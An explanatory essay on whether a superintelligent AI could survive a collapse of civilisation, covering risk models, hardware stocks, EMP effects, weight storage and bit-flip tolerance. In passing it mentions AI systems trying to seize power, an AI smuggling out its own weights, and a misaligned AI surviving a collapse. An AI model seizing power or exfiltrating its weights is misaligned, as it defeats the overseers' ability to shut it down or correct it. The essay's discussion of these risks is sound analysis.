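# Could superintelligent AI keep running after a collapse of civilisation?

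## The question and why it matters

A superintelligent AI would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet. Suppose people build one, and civilisation then collapses. A war or pandemic kills most people, the power grid fails, and computer chip factories stop. Could the AI keep running on the remaining machines, alone or with survivors' help, and for how long? Much of the answer depends on things engineers can already measure, such as how long disks hold data and how often processors fail.

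The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, mentions that he keeps a couple of freely downloadable language models on a USB stick, which he would use to help "reboot society" after a collapse. He likens it to a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". These models are far short of superintelligent and small enough to run on a laptop, but they still need a working laptop and electricity. A larger model would need more computing hardware and more power.

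### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the network enormous numbers of examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. The best-known kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

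Running a finished model is called inference, and it needs far less computing than training. Newer "reasoning" models have narrowed the gap a little, because they use more computing to work through many intermediate steps before they answer, but it is still very wide. Survivors who found one intact room of accelerators could not repeat the training of a frontier model, so nobody could replace its weights if they were lost. If the weights survived, that room might well be enough to run the model.

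Running an AI takes more than its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds the surrounding software, including the interface, the filters, and the "scaffolding" that gives a model memory and tools and lets it pursue a goal over many steps. Someone who saved the weights but lost the code for loading them could not run the model without replacing that code. It also matters who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so copies may sit on private machines all over the world. With a closed model, users send questions to the developer's service and never receive the weights.

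### Sisyphus risk

The question in this form comes from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Rerunning the Time of Perils*, a draft essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had argued that even a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would probably not derail civilisation for good, and he put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95%. On that view, a collapse is horrific for the people who live through it but matters much less than extinction for the long-run future.

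The essay gives a reason to take collapse more seriously. Suppose humanity builds superintelligent AI and aligns it, so that it reliably pursues what people want it to. If the AI does not survive a later collapse, the survivors' descendants will at some point build advanced AI again and have to solve alignment again. MacAskill defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. He uses "Sisyphus risk" to mean the extra existential risk, of extinction or permanent ruin, that comes from the possibility of such setbacks.

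His model is short. Let p be the probability that the first passage through the dangerous period ends in existential catastrophe. With probability 1 − p it does not. Let q be the probability that a catastrophic setback then follows, and assume that the second passage is exactly as dangerous as the first. For the second passage to end in disaster, three things must happen in turn: humanity gets through the first, suffers a setback, and fails the second time. The probability of that is (1 − p) × q × p, and the total is

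P = p + (1 − p)qp

MacAskill takes p from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which estimates existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, or 17%. He supposes that q is 10%. The added term is then 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total from 17% to about 18.4%. Allowing for third and fourth passages barely changes this. If E is the eventual risk with any number of setbacks, then E = p + (1 − p)qE, so E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q), or 18.5%.

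An extra 1.4 points is small compared with 17, but large compared with some of the risks that contribute to it. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that causes a setback after the arrival of advanced AI, and a 10% chance that the rerun then goes fatally wrong, the indirect risk from nuclear war is 0.5%, five times the direct risk.

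The calculation so far assumes that the AI is lost in the setback. Let s be the chance that a trustworthy superintelligent AI survives in working order and spares the survivors the second passage. The added term becomes (1 − p)q(1 − s)p. If s is 0.5, the 1.4 points fall to 0.7, and if s is 0.9, they fall to 0.14. This estimate of the AI's benefit is somewhat generous, because Ord's 17% includes engineered pandemics and other dangers that a surviving AI might not remove. Ord's figure for AI alone is 10%. Using that for the second passage gives about 0.8 points instead of 1.4, and this is the part of the risk that most directly depends on whether the AI survives.

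One commenter on the essay suggested building this into the definition, so that a setback would count as catastrophic if it destroyed every aligned superintelligent AI, regardless of how many years of other technological progress were lost. That definition seems to fit the argument better, because a society could fall back a century in most respects and still avoid the rerun if it kept one such system running.

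The other two quantities in the formula are also open to dispute. A commenter made a good objection to the assumption that the second passage is as dangerous as the first, using a comparison between two coins. A fair coin can come up tails on any toss. The second coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which, so the odds are even on the first toss, but if it comes up heads once, it always will. If alignment is like the second coin, because the methods either work or they don't, then one success is strong evidence that it would succeed again. MacAskill agreed that the risk from misaligned AI should therefore be lower in a rerun than in the first run. But he also suspects that present-day society is handling the problem unusually well, so a rerun could go worse. In his example, the first-run AI risk is 5%, the rerun risk is 20% and q is 10%, which adds about 2 points.

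Tom Davidson, who works with MacAskill at the research organisation Forethought, thinks 10% may be too high for q. Pandemics do not kill AI systems or robots, neither depends on farming, and a very small number of systems could hold the practical expertise of nearly every field. Durable AI would therefore affect the formula in two ways, by making setbacks rarer and by making those that did happen less likely to end in a rerun.

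### Would the AI be lost?

MacAskill thinks it very unlikely that a later civilisation could simply switch the old AI back on. He argues that without power and upkeep, nearly all digital archives are eventually lost to decay, corrosion or fire, and that the media designed to last for centuries tend to need sophisticated equipment to read. Hardware components also age, and a model needs the right drivers, operating system and libraries, some of which may require a licence check with a server that no longer exists. He adds that much of what researchers know about alignment is tacit knowledge, practical know-how they have not written down, and that a collapse that killed 90 to 99% of the population would kill most of the few people who have it.

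Davidson raised this question in a comment, calling it his biggest uncertainty about the essay. He asked how likely survivors would be to succeed if they tried hard to save and maintain the weights of a superintelligent AI. His hunch was that they very likely could, because for the first couple of decades they would still have the AI's advice, and perhaps robots, running on existing hardware. They could use that time to move the weights from solid-state drives to hard drives and later to something more durable. Then they would work out the easiest way to keep some computers going or make new ones, so that they could run a few superintelligences indefinitely.

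MacAskill and Davidson could both be right, because they describe different cases. MacAskill describes server rooms that nobody has maintained through decades without a grid. Davidson describes people who start work in the first years, while the machines still run and the AI can tell them what to do. The dispute is then about whether anyone tends the equipment early enough, and whether good advice can make up for missing parts and factories. The hunch is weakest on the second point, because an AI that knows exactly how to make a chip still needs the purified silicon and the machines to make it with.

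It also assumes that survivors would want to save the AI, which would depend on the disaster. In one of the essay's routes to collapse, AI systems try to seize power and people defeat them with terrible losses. In another, a popular movement bans advanced AI during a long decline. After either, the first survivors to reach a data centre might smash it.

Neither side gives measurements. MacAskill told readers that he had used AI as much as he could for the research and writing, and had gone from the basic idea to a draft in about a day. He asked them to point out anything that read like AI filler. One reader picked out the sentence about capacitors drying out and solder joints cracking, and another phrase from the same passage on hardware, as unlike his usual prose. The essay's technical claims may still be true, but they need to be checked against failure rates and retention tests, as does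 the "couple of decades" in the reply.

### With or without people, running or asleep

The answer can depend heavily on whether people look after the AI. If survivors carry fuel, clean filters, replace dead power supplies and follow instructions, the AI needs no body. If nobody helps, because everyone is dead or the survivors cannot or will not, the AI has to act through whatever robots and automated plant it controls. To last indefinitely, it would then have to be what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that it could use its machines and industry to go on copying itself if every human died. Davidson's comment, which mentions survivors and "maybe robotics", is mainly about the case where people help.

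An AI that runs continuously also differs from one that lies dormant until somebody revives it. Keeping retired models in storage is already ordinary practice. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, along with those it uses heavily in-house from then on. It retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number, but it wants to be able to bring them back. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The promise holds for at least the lifetime of the company. If a collapse destroyed Anthropic, the promise would end too, and the weights would last only as long as the disks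 that stored them.

*Model weight preservation*, an essay on how saving model weights bears on the welfare of AI systems, compares stored weights to DNA. A person grown from someone's DNA would not be that person, and a saved file may likewise do little for the survival of any mind that once ran on it. Survivors of a collapse who needed an engineer would care less about identity than about what a revived model could do. Weights would preserve its abilities because, unlike a human's DNA, they encode a model's psychology. But whatever a running copy has picked up since training is mostly held outside the weights, in temporary activity on the chips or in separate memory. An AI that had run a hydroelectric plant for five years would restart with its knowledge of hydraulics but none of that plant, unless someone had also saved its notes.

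Stored weights can also survive after people stop wanting them. The same essay reports Olle Häggström's worry that keeping the weights of a model with extremely dangerous capabilities may be reckless, since outsiders could steal them or an AI could smuggle them out. After a collapse, fewer people would be guarding the weights. If the AI was misaligned to begin with, s in the formula above no longer measures safety.

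Running an AI continuously uses electricity and wears out its machines, but the AI can advise survivors when they most need it and notice a failing disk in time to copy it. A dormant AI uses no electricity, but a disk may fail without anyone noticing. Decades later, someone must also know that the AI exists and be able to put together a machine to run it. If there are no people, an automatic system has to wake it. Running the AI occasionally, perhaps a few days a year, would reduce wear and still give someone a reason to check the copies.

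In every case, the AI needs several things at once to keep running. It needs a readable copy of its weights and the software to load them, stored on media that vary widely in how long they keep data without power. It needs working accelerators, with memory, cooling and power supplies, all of which age. The electricity must be steady enough not to damage this hardware, and people or robots must replace what breaks. Once the usable spares run out, someone has to make new chips, which today come from factories (fabs) that depend on suppliers across the world. A failure in the power or the repairs stops the AI, perhaps only until someone fixes it. Losing the last readable copy of the weights is permanent, at least until a rebuilt civilisation has the resources to train another model.

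## What a collapse would leave standing

A pandemic could kill most of the world's people without damaging any servers. A nuclear war would destroy some data centres and cut off power to most of the others. A slow decline over several generations could happen without sudden destruction, but people would probably use up the chips and spare parts long before it ended. What survivors have to work with depends on the kind of collapse, how many machines existed beforehand and where they were.

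### The world's accelerators

The research group Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from company accounts and analysts' reports. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. One physical chip can count as more than one H100-equivalent, and Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. According to the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If it tripled again in 2026, it would now be around 60 million.

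Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so their closed models run mostly on other companies' machines.

Most AI chips are probably in the United States, but ownership is only a rough guide to location. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* do not show where the chips are, and American firms often build data centres abroad. Epoch's separate map of large sites covers less than half of all AI chips.

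Judging by power use, fewer than 30 one-gigawatt campuses could hold all the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 gigawatts for an earlier count of 15 million. Epoch's power figures cover only the chips, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much, so a one-gigawatt campus could hold some 750,000 H100-equivalents. Most sites are smaller, so the real number of sites is higher.

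Some chips are always waiting to be installed. Epoch's totals leave out chips that manufacturers haven't sold, and a delivery can take weeks or months to install. If the total grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, or 250,000 a week, a four-week delay would leave a million in crates, assembly plants and unfinished data centres at any one time. The totals also leave out the gaming cards and ordinary processors in home computers, which are much slower but are almost everywhere people live.

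### A pandemic and an empty data centre

Of the possible causes of collapse, a pandemic would damage machines least. Homes, shops and warehouses would still hold working computers, and the grid would be undamaged, but it would fail if too few people came to run the power stations, control rooms and gas fields. Restarting it would be hard. The US Congress set up the EMP Commission to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks, and according to its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008), hydroelectric plants and small diesel units can start without outside electricity. Coal, nuclear and large gas plants need it to drive their pumps, fans and fuel systems. Operators must then add supply and demand in small matching steps, because a mismatch shifts the grid's frequency and shuts everything down again.

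When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre's servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Sites commonly store enough fuel for a day to a few days. A site that draws 100 megawatts burns roughly 600,000 litres a day, or about 17 road tanker loads, and after a collapse deliveries would stop. The EMP Commission described the same dependence for telephone exchanges, which run on batteries and then on generators until they need fuel from a transport system that may also have stopped.

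Cooling may fail before the fuel runs out. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water from the town supply, which depends on electric pumps. Without cooling, densely packed accelerators overheat within minutes, but they normally slow down and then shut themselves off before the heat damages them. Most of the hardware would therefore probably still be in working order when it stopped.

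Someone who arrived in the first hours could make the fuel last much longer by switching nearly everything off. Two days' fuel for the whole site would run a 100-kilowatt part of it for four or five years, given a generator of the right size. The fuel might not keep that long. Luisa Rodriguez says in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* that diesel keeps for about ten years and petrol for about five, but that seems generous for untreated fuel.

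Once the power is off, nobody controls the building's humidity, so moisture can condense on cold metal on a warm, wet day. Dust on circuit boards holds the damp and speeds up corrosion. In a hard winter, water left in the cooling pipes can freeze and split them. A blocked gutter or loose roof panel can ruin a hall that survived the collapse intact, and a small fire can spread because no fire brigade comes. Looters would probably want the diesel, batteries and copper more than the accelerators, which are useless to someone without electricity, but they could easily wreck the servers while stripping out the cables. This sequence is inferred from how the buildings work, not from observing an abandoned AI data centre, so the timing of the later stages is a guess.

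### A nuclear war

Blast and fire would destroy machines unevenly. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation argues that the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads could not directly target everyone, because people are too numerous and dispersed. Laptops are also too numerous and dispersed to target, but the largest AI campuses are few enough for an enemy to hit deliberately. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, is also next to Washington, a likely target.

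Smoke from burning cities could then block sunlight for years. Rodriguez cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10°C in the Southern. Solar panels would produce less, and almost everyone's first task would be finding food. She also thinks it plausible that some of the world's 440 or so civilian reactors would melt down as their backup generators broke. An undamaged data centre downwind of a meltdown might be too dangerous to enter.

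An electromagnetic pulse could reach much further than the blast. When a weapon explodes more than about 30 kilometres up, its gamma rays knock electrons off air molecules, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, producing an intense burst of radio energy. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) describes this fast pulse, E1, as peaking within a few nanoseconds and lasting about a microsecond. The power of the bomb matters much less for E1 than for blast. A burst at 200 kilometres could cover about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, though the field weakens away from the point where it is strongest. The next phase, E2, resembles lightning, so the grid's lightning protection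 can probably cope with it unless E1 has already damaged that protection.

### Long lines and transformers

The slow phase, E3, can last for minutes. The explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives current through long conductors. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) puts the induced voltage at tens of volts per kilometre in the worst place. E3 threatens the grid but not small devices, because the voltage increases with the length of the conductor. At 20 volts per kilometre, a 200-kilometre power line has 4,000 volts between its ends, while a two-metre laptop cable has 0.04 volts.

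The current enters and leaves the line through the transformers at each end, which connect to the ground. Grid current alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the E3 current flows almost steadily in one direction. As Birchfield describes in research for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), this current can saturate a transformer's iron core during part of each cycle, so the core cannot be magnetised further. The magnetic field then spreads into other metal parts and heats them. The transformer also draws extra reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage, and distorts the current in ways that can trip protective equipment. Enough saturated transformers can black out a region even if none burns out.

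A severe geomagnetic storm, which occurs when a solar eruption disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, does the same thing without a bomb and without E1. In the storm of March 1989, seven devices that supported the voltage on the Hydro-Québec grid shut down, and the grid blacked out less than 90 seconds after the first shutdown. About 6 million people lost power for several hours. According to the EMP Commission, the storm also wrecked a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey and damaged two in southern England. Salem had access to a replacement, but the normal wait for one was a year.

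Experts disagree about how badly a nuclear pulse would damage the grid. The EMP Commission considered regional collapse virtually certain and estimated that restoring power from the edges of the blackout would take weeks to months at best. After three years of laboratory tests and modelling, EPRI (2019) found that a pulse could cause a regional blackout, but it expected little damage to large transformers and no national blackout lasting many months. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities had first protected their equipment against E1. *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019) praised EPRI's tests of protective relays, but warned that relying on its methods would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI's Randy Horton cautioned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts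 and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything", while the work so far covered only the transmission system.

EPRI's recovery times also assume that the rest of society can send crews and spare parts, which it couldn't do after a general nuclear war. But survivors who want to power one building need only a few undamaged transformers, not a national grid, so EPRI's finding about transformers is encouraging for them if it holds.

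### What tests show about computers

Between 1987 and 1988 the US Army exposed 91 consumer items, from toys to medical equipment, to simulated fast pulses. Ellis (1989), in *Consumer Electronics Testing to Fast-Rise EMP (VEMPS II Development)*, reported the results at three peak field strengths:

| Peak field (kilovolts per metre) | Items upset or damaged | Items damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 18 | 1, unconfirmed |
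| 12.4 | 25 | 1 |
| 16.6 | 33 | 6 |

Most of the upsets were glitches, or lock-ups that ended when someone switched the item off and on again. An IBM PC AT locked up and recovered, but a cheaper Leading Edge computer failed at the highest setting.

The tested items were running and connected to power, telephone or aerial cables, arranged to pick up as much energy as possible. Ellis concluded that without those cables the electronics could absorb only small amounts directly. The EMP Commission's model likewise gave a 200-foot network cable about seven times the surge of a 25-foot one. An unplugged laptop in a drawer would therefore probably survive, but this is inferred from tests on connected equipment. The strongest field in the Army tests was also only a third of the 50 kilovolts per metre that EPRI uses for the worst location, and today's chips have much finer circuits than those of the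 1980s.

Equipment that is plugged in is less likely to survive. Desktop computers were among the most easily upset or damaged items in the EMP Commission's tests. The Commission also offered a crude rule that doubling the field multiplies the damage by about ten. Applying that rule to Ellis's result of 6 damaged items out of 91 gives damage to about two-thirds of items at 33 kilovolts per metre and to nearly all of them at 50. Real losses in a data centre could be much lower, because metal in the building and the racks blocks part of the pulse and optical fibre does not pick up a surge. Neither set of tests included an accelerator server. After a war with high-altitude bursts, the best places to look for working hardware would be warehouses, shop shelves and cupboards, along with data centres in countries the pulse did not reach.

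### A slow decline

Suppose instead that economies shrink for a century, trade declines and chip factories gradually close. Power stations keep running for decades, and at first nearly everyone with the relevant skills is alive. But owners respond to shortages by running their accelerators for longer, taking parts from broken servers, using up the stock in warehouses and selling old machines for their metal. Home computers are also worn out and scrapped, though more slowly. By the time anyone would call it a collapse, the millions of nearly new accelerators of the 2020s might be reduced to a few halls of worn-out machines. This case could well leave the least usable hardware of the three, even though no sudden disaster destroyed it.

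Skills can also disappear without a disaster. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez compares teaching to copying. Most pupils end up worse than their teacher, so a craft needs enough learners for a few to match or beat the teacher. She mentions Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats. If only a dozen people in each generation learned to maintain accelerators, that skill could disappear in the same way.

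If the decline were slow, a government or company that saw it coming would have time to buy and set aside sealed spares and a dedicated power plant. It might not want to, especially if it blamed AI for the decline.

### People and skills

Rodriguez works through three cases to ask whether humanity would die out. In the first, half the world dies but nothing else is damaged, and she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. In the second, a nuclear war and nuclear winter kill 90%, leaving 800 million people, of whom between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions survive the famine that follows. In the third, 99.99% die, leaving 800,000, most of whom she expects to be able to feed themselves. Leftover food, fuel and tools give the survivors what she calls a grace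 period. She estimates that it would last between a year and a decade in the first two cases, and longer when fewer people share the stocks.

These numbers are rough. She spent only a few hours on most of the questions, and her calculation of the grace period assumes that people eat the food before it spoils. Her judgement that extinction is unlikely also depends partly on scattered groups failing more or less independently. The estimate of violence is especially uncertain. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after disasters, and she gives this finding more weight in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, but none of the disasters the sociologists have studied left people without hope of outside help.

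She is fairly optimistic about skills. The most useful knowledge tends to be widely held, so survivors would lose some knowledge of brain surgery before they lost the germ theory of disease. No one person knows how to run a whole power grid, but the knowledge is spread across many workers and manuals, and some of both would remain. By her count, plenty of chemists with doctorates would be left after 99% of people had died. Deaths had to reach about 99.99% before she began to think that some critical jobs would certainly lose everyone who could do them.

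Far fewer people work on AI hardware than in chemistry. Suppose that 100,000 people know how to bring a rack of accelerators back into service. If deaths were random, 10,000 of them would survive a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, but only 10 would survive one that killed 99.99%. Those 10 might be on different continents and unaware of each other. But deaths would not be random. Most engineers live in or near cities, which a nuclear war would hit first, and the places that Rodriguez thinks could best keep farming through a nuclear winter, such as Australia and New Zealand, are far from most of the world's accelerators.

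A superintelligent AI could teach many of the missing skills, but someone would first have to get it running without its help. A few competent technicians with the right manuals might be enough, if they reached the building before damp or looting ruined the equipment.

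## What must be saved, and how copying protects it

Even if a model's weights survive on an undamaged disk, a technician can't run the model without a description of the calculations that use them and several layers of software to carry out those calculations.

| Item | What it does | Could survivors replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Only by training a new model |
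| Model description | Gives the order of the calculations and their constants | Perhaps, by long trial and error |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered word fragments and back | Perhaps, much as one breaks a cipher |
| Inference code | Carries out the calculations | Yes, from a good description |
| Drivers | Pass work from the operating system to the accelerators | Very hard without the maker's documents |
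| Firmware | Starts and controls each chip from inside | Usually not |
| Operating system | Runs the machine | Yes, copies are everywhere |
| Written instructions | Explain to a stranger how to assemble all this | Yes, but slowly |

The model description is short, but small details in it matter. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for any piece of text. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, gives the arithmetic for part of a layer. The input is 7,168 numbers. The model scores 896 experts, adds a stored correction to each score and picks the 16 highest. It then mixes those experts' outputs in proportion to the scores without the corrections. Inside each expert, two intermediate values g and u combine as

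[4 tanh(g/4) σ(g)] × [25 tanh(u/25)]

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and σ is a similar curve between 0 and 1. Someone who had only the weights could work out most of the layer's dimensions from the sizes of the stored tables. But the constants 4 and 25 aren't weights, and neither is the rule about when to leave out the corrections. Without the original code or a description, that person would have to guess them and see whether sensible text came out.

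A large model can be difficult to start even when all the necessary hardware and software are available. On Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3, a user describes getting it to run on 16 Nvidia H200 accelerators in two machines. The user tried two serving programs. vLLM failed because a bug filled the accelerators' memory with weights and left too little room to run the model. SGLang worked after the user specified which network connection the machines should use and moved a temporary folder in which 16 processes were overwriting each other's files. The model then started in 13 minutes.

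This user had an internet connection and an official recipe. Survivors would have neither, and the page's standard instructions begin by downloading software. An archive therefore needs the exact software versions that worked, and the obvious way to test it is to start the model from the archive alone on a machine disconnected from the network. In comments under *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* on the forum LessWrong, one person suggested something similar for retired models, proposing to restart them from time to time. Another thought that a monthly run would need negligible computing, but that reinstalling all the supporting software might be expensive.

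### Moving a model to other chips

The weights are not tied to one chip maker, but fast inference code is, because it consists largely of small programs, called kernels, that programmers have tuned for one family of accelerators. Kimi K3's weights use a 4-bit number format that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips handle directly. In the user's test, the model still worked on the older H200, but it ran more slowly because that chip has to convert the weights first, and one of the recommended speed settings did not run at all.

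Developers already adapt models to run on chips from different makers. Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on its own accelerators, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Meta's open-weight Muse Spark Open runs on Nvidia, AMD and Apple hardware, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance*. One of the programs that can load it, llama.cpp, also runs on ordinary processors.

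To do the same after a collapse, a programmer would probably start by following the description step by step to write a slow version for an ordinary processor. Most of the steps are matrix multiplications, with a few functions such as tanh in between. If intermediate results from the original machine had been saved, the programmer could check each layer against them, then write faster code for whatever accelerators were available. A superintelligent AI still running could do most of this itself, which is a good reason to do it early.

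Firmware is harder to replace, because recent Nvidia accelerators accept only firmware that carries Nvidia's cryptographic signature. Even survivors who understood the chip well enough to write their own would need the original files, some of which come with the driver. MacAskill's worry about licence checks is less serious for open models, because vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, which can run them, are open source.

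### How large the files are

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The file size in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits used for each, divided by eight. A trillion parameters take 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits each and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

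The largest open-weight models of late 2026 are in this range. Besides the models from Moonshot and Meta, they include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which NVIDIA lists at 2.4 trillion parameters, and Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB | 1.2 TB |
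| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2.0 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 0.4 TB |

Real files are slightly larger. The original Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot distributes it in 4-bit form. Hyperstack, a cloud company, added up its files and got 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the excess comes from the shared scale that the format stores for each small block of weights.

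Kimi K3's weights fit on one 2 TB drive. A 20 TB hard drive would hold 12 copies, and writing each copy at 200 megabytes a second takes a little over two hours. The supporting software probably adds a few tens of gigabytes. Nobody knows how large a superintelligent model would be, but even one ten times the size of Kimi K3 would fit on a single large hard drive if its weights were stored at 4 bits each. Storage space is therefore unlikely to stop survivors from keeping the weights, though running the model takes far more equipment.

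### Who holds copies

Open weights spread widely. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), people have downloaded Chinese open-weight language models more than 10 billion times. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counted 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for 15 notable new releases.

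The number of surviving copies must be much smaller, because a company may download the same model every time it starts a server, and people delete models when better ones appear. The 15 releases ranged from 0.56 billion to 952 billion parameters, and few private users have much use for a file of a terabyte or more. Cloud companies are probably the important holders of the largest models. Krywko (2026) describes in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* how Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organisations host the model on their own machines. Muse Spark Open is likewise available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Hugging Face.

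These widely held models are close to the best. In a comparison by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, which Head Topics reported in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed Claude model had reached 64 days earlier. Most of the leading open models were two to six months behind closed models when they were released. If that gap stayed the same, a superintelligent model with open weights might exist within months of the first closed one. But developers or governments could well decide that such a model was too dangerous to release.

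Closed weights are stored in far fewer places, probably the data centres that developers rent, though they don't publish a list. Developers also have to guard the weights against theft. If they encrypt the stored files, survivors will need the key as well as the disk, and a key kept only on a few specialised servers could be lost before the weights are.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's promise to preserve its old models' weights went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. But safety can also require destroying weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that a developer must be able to shut down a dangerous AI quickly, and says that data centres should, "to put it vividly", have sprinklers filled with gasoline. A developer that could destroy every copy in an emergency might also do so by mistake,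 or in a panic as society collapsed.

### The small-book argument

One commenter on MacAskill's essay doubted that losing the files would matter so much, arguing that the most important algorithmic ideas in AI could fit into a small book if readers were prepared to do a lot of grunt work. This is plausible, since the arithmetic of Kimi K3's experts takes up one paragraph above, and a whole model repeats a few such calculations many times. A book also needs no electricity, and a printer can make thousands of copies.

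But a 300-page book holds about a megabyte of text, and Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 million times as much. Nobody can work out the weights from the algorithms alone. The book's readers would have to collect the training data again, though much of it came from a web that would no longer exist, and then build tens of thousands of accelerators. They would then face the dangers of developing superintelligent AI a second time, which saving the old AI was supposed to avoid.

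Another commenter suggested that a book on how to build AI could make things worse if it left out how to align it, but wondered whether knowing how to build capable systems might help with alignment research the second time around. The book would be most valuable to someone who also had the weights, because it would explain how to write new inference code for them.

### What a few wrong bits do

Weights can survive with slight damage, and the effect depends on which bits are wrong. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and seven give the fraction. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect of flipping each bit. A flip in the fraction changes a weight by at most half its value. A flip in exponent bit p, counting from 0, multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2^p. For the top bit, p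 is 7 and the factor is 2^128, so a weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10^38.

They then flipped random bits in two of Meta's Llama models and tested them on four-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, began to lose accuracy when one bit in 10 billion was wrong. At one in a billion, its answers were no better than chance in every trial. Its weights contain about 128 billion bits, so that error rate would flip only about 128 of them, and about eight of those would be the top exponent bit of a weight. The tests also flipped bits in intermediate values during the calculation, so damage to the stored weights alone might do somewhat less harm.

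Integer weights seem to tolerate more bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped 3 bits in every 10,000 in OPT-125M, a much smaller model with 8-bit integer weights. The model stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials but failed badly in 26 (5.2%). One likely reason is that a flip in an 8-bit integer can move the weight by at most half of its range, so the weight can't become astronomically large. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is loose.

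There is also some evidence that mixture-of-experts models tolerate faults better. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single faults into three open models on 13 tasks and found that the mixture-of-experts design could partly correct errors. This is encouraging for models like Kimi K3, in which a damaged expert would affect only the text that the model sends to it.

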